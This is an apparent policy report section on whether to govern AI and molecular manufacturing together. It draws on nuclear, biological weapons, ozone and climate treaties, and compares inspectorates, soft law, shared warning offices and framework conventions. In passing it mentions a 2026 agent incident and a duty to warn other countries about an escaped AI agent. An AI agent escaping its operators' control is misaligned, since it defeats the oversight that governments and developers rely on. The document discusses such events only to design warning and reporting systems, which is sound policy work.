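Writers on AI cite nuclear inspection more often than any other precedent, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. The lesson that applies best to AI is to control a scarce physical input. Advanced chips come from very few factories, much as bomb material comes from a few kinds of plant. One of the reviewed works argues that checking AI could be about as manageable as nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrated on hardware.

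Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and the nuclear field has no equivalent to releasing a trained model that anyone can copy. In that respect a model is more like a microbe, since a single sample is enough to grow more. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb, and that amount stays stable, whereas an equivalent threshold for AI could shrink tenfold every year.

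Hatz values the nuclear analogy largely for its warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from everyone else. The MIRI draft partly avoids the Baruch Plan's mistake because it would give up the American lead in AI, but it would still give two countries vetoes that no other country had. A bigger obstacle is that neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to let inspectors in.

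Biological weapons are the most discouraging precedent. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. An AI company could make much the same complaint. The MIRI draft would limit inspectors' access, for example by forbidding them to take data away from a training site. That protects secrets better than the United States assumed inspections could, but a developer would still have to show its code to officials from a rival power.

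### What would correspond to chips in molecular manufacturing

An input is worth tracking if dangerous work requires it, few factories make it and ordinary people seldom need it. AI chips roughly meet all three conditions. Scanning tunnelling microscopes do not, because scientists around the world use them to study surfaces. Inspecting every one would burden many laboratories, and governments would learn almost nothing about weapons.

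A better candidate might be a future instrument that works with many probes at once, or the specially designed molecules it would use as tools. Nobody can yet tell which would be scarce, because nobody has built a factory that uses them.

The nanofactory itself would correspond to the data centre, and its power use gives a rough idea of how visible it would be. Freitas's estimate of 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram implies that a factory making one kilogram of products a day would use about 1.2 kilowatts, as much as a small electric heater and less than two H100s. Satellites would not detect that. If the factory weighed a kilogram and took a day to build a copy of itself, and every copy did the same, the factories would use more power than 10,000 H100s after 13 days. Intelligence agencies could probably find them then if they were in one place. A week later they would use more than a gigawatt,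 about the output of a large power station.

On those assumptions, inspectors who relied on heat would have about a week's warning. They might have more, because the country would need a gigawatt of electricity to finish and its factories might copy themselves more slowly. They would have less if the first factory were larger. Governments would therefore want to know about the first nanofactory before it began to copy itself.

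Gubrud called in 1997 for intrusive checks, which might show whether countries were complying, though he did not think ordinary arms control between armed rivals would be enough. Altmann proposed preventive arms control, meaning limits on military technologies before armies adopt them. He wanted restrictions on very small military robots and a moratorium on non-medical implants in soldiers. As a first step, he suggested more openness about military research.

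Altmann's limits apply to a weapon however a country makes it, so governments could adopt them without settling whether nanofactories are possible. Inspectors would struggle to find insect-sized robots in storage, but they could watch for tests, training and the vehicles needed to carry the robots. The limits would do little about a country that kept a permitted factory and started making weapons only when a crisis came. Gubrud's intrusive checks are closer to what governments would need for that problem, but governments would find them much harder to accept.

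A nanofactory or a data centre could switch from permitted to forbidden work as soon as somebody loaded a different file, so the machine's controls matter more than its appearance. The nanofactory that Phoenix and Treder imagined in 2003 would make only designs with an approved digital signature. Scher and colleagues mention a similar option for AI, in which new chips would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Both schemes need controls that a government can't break even when it has physical possession of the machine, and engineers have not yet shown that they can build such controls.

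### How much one inspectorate could share

A single team has inspected several kinds of weapon before. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The specialists had the same legal powers and could compare documents and interviews. In 1995 they showed that Iraq could not account for tonnes of imported material for growing bacteria, and Iraq soon admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors had uncovered a programme that was almost invisible from outside by counting one of its inputs. But the Security Council imposed these inspections on a defeated country, and nobody could impose them on the United States or China.

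An inspectorate for AI and molecular manufacturing could use the same rules for entering sites, protecting whistleblowers and keeping commercial secrets for both technologies. Satellite analysts searching for undeclared data centres could also detect an undeclared factory by its heat. Research on tamper-proof locks is probably the best reason to combine the work, since both technologies need such locks and neither has one that would stop a determined state.

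Inspecting AI and inspecting nanotechnology would require different specialists. Someone who can tell from network traffic that a data centre is training a model could not judge whether a new molecular tool was a breakthrough, and a surface chemist could not read the training code. AI inspection would also need far more people, because data centres would have to be watched day and night, whereas a handful of chemists could cover the relevant nanotechnology laboratories.

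If those few chemists recognised the scarce input to molecular manufacturing while only two or three laboratories had it, inspectors could keep count of it from the beginning. With AI, governments began to think about tracking chips only after companies had sold millions of them, which is why existing chips are so hard to find.

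## Whether to govern the risks together or separately

An inspectorate for both AI and molecular manufacturing could use some of the same tools and legal powers for each, but few of the same staff. How much to combine is also a question for treaties, scientific reviews and warning systems. Joint governance could mean anything from a shared warning system to a world authority with power over every dangerous technology, and an argument for the first may not support the second.

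### How the risks are linked

Each technology could be used to get around controls on the other. The MIRI draft treaty relies on counting chips, but a nanofactory able to make advanced chips would let a government fill a secret data centre without buying anything that inspectors track. AI could do much of the design work for a nanofactory, and rules written only for today's microscopes would not cover that work.

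Governments have overlooked such links before. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes how the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. One environmental treaty therefore made the goals of another harder to meet. No body had the authority to settle the conflict, and governments did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016.

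A crisis could also spread from one technology to the other. A government that thought its rival was close to a working nanofactory might abandon its limits on AI to catch up on the design work. An AI agreement could then collapse for reasons its experts had never studied.

Joint rules might also cover technologies that nobody has thought of yet. The biological and chemical weapons conventions ban work based on its purpose, and Rhodes and Kemp note that member countries have repeatedly said the conventions apply to every scientific advance in their fields. Governments could similarly ban machines designed to copy themselves in the wild, whatever they are made of.

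### Why one agreement could be worse than two

An AI agreement has to restrain a few very large companies that already have products, customers and rivals, whereas molecular manufacturing involves a handful of researchers and no product. If the two were negotiated together, disputes over which microscopes to regulate could delay an AI agreement for years while companies trained several new generations of models.

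Delay matters more for AI because its danger may come sooner. If Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent risk from AI falls entirely within the next 20 years, the risk is about 0.5 per cent a year. An agreement that halved it would remove about 0.25 percentage points each year, so a two-year delay would add 0.5 points of risk. The 2008 Oxford survey implies a yearly risk of extinction from nanotechnology weapons of about 0.06 per cent, so the delay would add as much risk as those weapons pose in eight years. A three-month delay would add only about one year's worth, which might be worth accepting to get a clause on new ways of making chips. All of these figures are guesses, but a long wait looks hard to justify unless nanotechnology is much closer than it seems.

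Negotiating on two risks separately can bring agreement on one sooner while leaving the other unresolved, as happened with biological and chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, since a ban on them looked easier to negotiate. Governments agreed on a biological weapons ban by 1972 but didn't finish the chemical convention until 1993. If they had insisted on a single treaty, they might have had no ban on making biological weapons for another two decades.

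However, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention still has none. Once the easier biological agreement existed, governments that disliked inspection could leave it unchanged. A quick AI agreement could also stay incomplete, so it should include a date for negotiating the parts it leaves out.

### Six considerations from other institutions

Cihon and colleagues considered whether a single institution should govern AI, and compared the histories of trade, environmental and other agreements under six headings. They did not discuss nanotechnology; the last column of the table applies their reasoning to a body that covers both AI and molecular manufacturing.

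| Consideration | Favours | Evidence from other fields | Effect of combining AI and nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | One institution | Environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization | More authority to settle conflicts between rules |
| Efficiency and participation | One institution | Hundreds of environmental agreements strain small delegations | Fewer meetings for a small state to attend |
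| Slowness and brittleness | Several institutions | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months among 125 countries from 1986 | A longer agenda, and a failure that would damage both efforts |
| Breadth against depth | Several institutions | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | Opponents of either set of rules could weaken both |
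| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Campaigners left a stalled forum and won a ban on landmines, but rich countries also moved patent talks to forums that suited them | Fewer ways to avoid the rules, but fewer alternatives if talks stall |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements eventually merged, but this took decades | Easier to notice links between the technologies |

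The trade figures exaggerate the effect of adding countries, because the later talks also covered services, farming and intellectual property. They are therefore better evidence against combining subjects, since a treaty on both AI and nanotechnology would have a longer agenda than one on either alone, even with the same members.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be worth having if it covered a coherent set of issues, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". A body that failed could discredit later attempts, and one that survived but did little could prevent a better one from being created. In 2019 the United States blocked a Canadian and French proposal for an international panel on AI at the G7, a group of rich democracies, and the talks moved to the OECD. The proposal might have been abandoned if the G7 had been the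 only possible forum.

Until the case for a central body is clearer, Cihon and colleagues suggest monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, help one another and fill gaps without being told to. AI governance fills gaps fairly well. Within a few months of the 2026 agent incident, governments had announced an incident channel and companies had signed the Paris Call. Nanotechnology governance does badly, since its chemicals and standards committees have met for about 20 years without taking up molecular manufacturing. Separate bodies seem to fill gaps after an accident has frightened people, which is too late for a technology whose first accident could be catastrophic.

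### What climate agreements suggest

In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) make a stronger case for separate agreements. They use "regime complex" to mean a loosely connected set of agreements and institutions with no overall authority. They grant that an ideal single system would probably work better, but they compare regime complexes only with single systems that governments might accept.

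Different parts of the climate problem need different rules, and governments that have built an institution resist replacing it. Separate agreements let each country accept the rules it finds tolerable, and let negotiators change one part without renegotiating the rest.

A single system can also become a monopoly that is hard to fix. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could count emissions cuts that they paid for in poorer ones. Studies that Keohane and Victor cite suggest that perhaps two-thirds or more of the resulting credits did not represent real cuts, yet the scheme was very hard to change. Kazakhstan asked for more than a decade to join the countries with binding limits so that it could trade emissions, but the treaty's procedures kept it out.

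Keohane and Victor don't think that every loose arrangement is good. They propose six criteria, which give a poor result for AI and nanotechnology in late 2026:

- Coherence, meaning that the parts support one another. The AI forums ask for similar things, such as outside testing, but have almost no connection with the nanotechnology committees.
- Accountability, meaning that others can hold members to a standard and penalise failure. Nobody can penalise a company for breaking the Paris Call.
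- Effectiveness, meaning suitable rules and reasonable compliance. The tests for nanomaterials do well here, but molecular manufacturing has no rules to comply with.
- Determinacy, meaning rules clear enough to plan around. The United States and China have published no threshold for using their incident channel.
- Sustainability, meaning that the arrangement can survive a shock. The OECD's committee has lasted for two decades, whereas much of the AI diplomacy depends on a few current leaders.
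- Epistemic quality, meaning that rules fit the science and can change with it. The UN's scientific panel helps with AI, but no official body reviews progress in molecular manufacturing.

Keohane and Victor found that the climate arrangements of 1997 to 2008 did not score well on any of the six criteria. Their argument also fits climate change better than AI. Every tonne of carbon that a club of willing countries avoids emitting helps the climate, even if other countries do nothing. A club of careful AI developers can greatly reduce the danger, but one careless developer outside it could still cause a catastrophe. Loose agreements are therefore a reasonable way to start governing AI, but they are not enough on their own.

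### Whether a strong authority would be the greater danger

The economist Bryan Caplan worries that people who fear other catastrophes will build a world government that becomes totalitarian. In an extract on Econlib (2005), he points out that the worst totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China opened its economy after Mao.

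Caplan argues that such a government needs successors who still believe in the system. If it isolates them from freer countries, it falls behind its rivals, and if it doesn't, they may lose faith. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind and could isolate its people completely. The Cato Institute adds that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere.

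AI makes Caplan's worry more serious. He thought the main technological danger was anything that solved the problem of succession. An AI system that enforced a dead ruler's wishes, or replaced police officers who might refuse an order, could do that.

The surveillance in Bostrom's vulnerable world would give such a government a powerful tool. He imagines everyone wearing a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert an officer if somebody seemed to be preparing mass destruction. The system would cost about $140 a person each year, or roughly $1.1 trillion worldwide. Bostrom warns that a bad ideology could capture a world government and never allow an alternative, and he does not say whether the protection would be worth the danger.

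Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5 per cent, according to Econlib (2008). He also says that anyone his chapter frightens is taking him too seriously. Spread evenly, his estimate is about 0.5 per cent per century. Suppose that a strong authority would halve the 10 per cent risk that Ord assigns to AI over the next century, and that lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction. The authority would then do more harm than good only if it raised the risk of tyranny by more than 5 percentage points, to about eleven times Caplan's average. A world government with total surveillance might well do that, but a small inspectorate almost certainly would not.

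The main reply is that governing AI or nanotechnology does not require a world government. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for decades, even though it has no army and states can expel its inspectors. An AI inspectorate could similarly monitor a few hundred data centres without surveilling the public.

That reply would weaken if inspections eventually had to reach ordinary computers or desktop nanofactories. An agreement could guard against this expansion by setting a minimum size for the sites inspectors may monitor and requiring every member to ratify any change. The agreement would then stop working at some point, but governments would have to decide openly whether to accept more surveillance.

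Doing nothing also risks tyranny. A country that won an AI race by a wide margin might be able to dominate the rest without any treaty. Bostrom also argues that governments might build a worse surveillance system in a panic after an attack than they would in calmer times. This is a fair reason to design limited powers in advance, though an existing system is also easier to misuse.

A few powerful states are more likely than a world dictator to misuse an inspectorate, especially if only they have vetoes, as in the MIRI draft. Safeguards include inspectors from many countries, powers that lapse unless members renew them, and courts that can hear complaints.

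### The case for soft law and separate governments

Some critics favour much weaker measures than an inspectorate. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, an R Street Institute study, Thierer (2023) calls a global AI regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". He argues that countries will not give up AI capabilities that their adversaries are developing, and that forceful controls could start the wars they are meant to prevent. One prominent writer on AI, for example, had suggested that governments consider air strikes on data centres.

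Thierer would rely on constant communication, voluntary standards, small groups of governments and professional bodies, similar to how many separate organisations run the internet. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Lerner (2018) opposes global governance of existential threats more generally. He thinks the threats are too different for one solution, that competing governments provide useful backups, and that voters can hold a national government to account more easily than a distant international body.

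Their view of the politics has held up well. The United States still rejects global control of AI, and most commitments that governments and companies made in 2026 were voluntary. Soft law also suits tasks where everyone gains from doing the same thing, such as using a common test. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, treat soft law as a way to make some progress while governments are slow to agree on binding rules.

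Soft law works much less well when following a rule means losing to a rival that ignores it. A voluntary promise to delay a dangerous model is weakest when the delay would set the developer back most. Lerner's point about accountability also applies mainly to a government's own voters, since the people of Barbados can't vote out an American government that fails to supervise an AI company.

Thierer repeats the claim that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" for nanotechnology, among other fields. That is hard to believe for molecular manufacturing, because governments never adopted any of the rules that small groups proposed for it. Uncertain chemistry and a lack of money better explain its slow progress.

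Thierer accepts that treaties can help against some malicious uses of AI. The remaining disagreement is over which rules need to be binding. A duty to warn other countries about an escaped AI agent is a good candidate for a binding rule, because it would take little effort to obey and would not slow research.

### Shared warnings with separate rules

Governments could watch for dangers together, through an office like the proposed UN Office on Strategic Threats, and leave the rules to separate bodies. The office would keep a list of contacts in every country so that it could pass an alert about an AI agent to the testing institutes and the countries at risk.

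The office's most useful work would be on links between the technologies. For example, if chemists reported a new way to make chips, the office could tell AI inspectors that their chip count might soon be incomplete. An office that dealt only with information could start within a year or two, and an argument over nanotechnology would not delay a rule on AI.

It would be hard to abuse as long as it had no power to search or punish anyone. But a government that expected an alert to embarrass it might stay silent, so it would work much better if a separate agreement made reporting compulsory.

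### A framework with a protocol for each technology

A framework convention would add legal duties in stages. The ozone treaties are the best-known example. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, whose members agreed to cooperate on research, monitor the ozone layer and exchange information. It set no limits on chemicals, but it let members negotiate protocols, which each country could join or refuse.

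Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments already had a forum in which to respond, and they adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It would take effect once at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. The protocol therefore needed most of the large users, but countries that hardly used the chemicals could not delay it.

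The protocol also gave poorer countries ten more years to meet its limits, and in 1990 members created a fund to help them pay for substitutes. Since then, a vote to tighten the limits has needed a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others, so neither group can outvote the other.

A convention on emerging technologies could work similarly. Members would agree to report dangerous accidents, support a joint scientific review and meet every year. An AI protocol might begin with a register of chips and add inspections later. It could take effect once countries with two-thirds of the world's AI computing power had joined. That would probably let the United States block it by staying out, but an AI agreement without the United States would have little effect.

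A nanotechnology protocol might at first require only that laboratories report certain results, such as a machine that makes its own parts. Members could ban free-living replicators early, because no industry would lose money, and leave rules for nanofactories until somebody knew how one would work. Separate protocols would be easier to negotiate than the single treaty Wilson proposed, since a government could join one without accepting the other.

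The ozone treaties are weaker evidence for this plan than they seem. Keohane and Victor think the treaties succeeded mainly because cheap substitutes became available. The Vienna Convention has also had only one protocol, so it does not show that one framework can cover several subjects.

A 1979 convention on air pollution, mainly among European and North American countries, is better evidence for that. Its first protocol, in 1984, funded a shared monitoring network, and later ones set separate rules for sulphur, nitrogen oxides, heavy metals and other pollutants. Members could agree on one pollutant while still arguing about another, and they used the same measurements for several pollutants.

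The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has separate protocols for different weapons. In 1995 its members banned blinding laser weapons before any army routinely used them, an encouraging precedent for nanotechnology. But the members decide by consensus, and Rhodes and Kemp found in 2019 that the convention's talks on autonomous weapons had produced nothing and that the great powers had shown little interest. A new convention should therefore let willing countries adopt a protocol without everyone's consent.

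Speed is the main difficulty. The Montreal Protocol took effect almost four years after governments adopted the Vienna Convention. If the computation needed to train a given AI model falls tenfold each year, it would fall about 6,000-fold in that time. Negotiators would therefore have to leave numerical limits out of the treaty's main text and let members change them quickly by vote.

### How the designs compare

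| Design | Speed | Coverage | Legitimacy for smaller states | Safety against abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regimes, as in 2026 | Fast for AI | Omits molecular manufacturing and most links | Mixed, because the most important talks exclude them | Good, since no body has much power |
| Soft law and informal networks | Fastest | Wide, but easy to ignore | Poor if companies and rich countries write the standards | Good, apart from company influence |
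| Shared warnings, separate rules | Fairly fast | Every threat, but only for information | Good if all countries receive the alerts | Good |
| Framework with protocols | Slow at first, faster later | Good among countries that join | Good with fair voting and money to help | Fairly good if each inspectorate has limited powers |
| One binding treaty with a strong expert body | Slow | Widest on paper | Mixed, with equal votes but costly duties | Weaker, because one body controls several fields |
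| World authority with mass surveillance | Probably slowest, except after a disaster | Nearly complete | Poor unless small states share control | Very poor |

Smaller states have good reason to want fewer forums, because a ministry with two experts can't cover meetings in New York, Geneva, Paris and Shanghai. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published by the China-based World Internet Conference, argues for a system centred on the UN, partly so that less developed countries have a fair say. The report also promotes China's proposal for a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which could add to the number of meetings unless it replaced some existing forums.

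Shared warnings with separate rules look best for the next few years, because they would take little effort to extend to molecular manufacturing and would not delay coordination on AI. The framework convention looks better in the long run, because some institution will eventually need the power to make binding rules for both. A single strong treaty would offer little more protection than a framework with protocols that most of the important countries had joined, and it would be much harder to agree on and easier to misuse.

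Governments can act on AI before they finish the framework. They could first adopt a short agreement on reporting AI incidents, with a clause letting members turn it into a protocol later. The United States might accept that agreement while rejecting the rest of the plan, and countries that wanted to go further could begin work on the convention without the United States.
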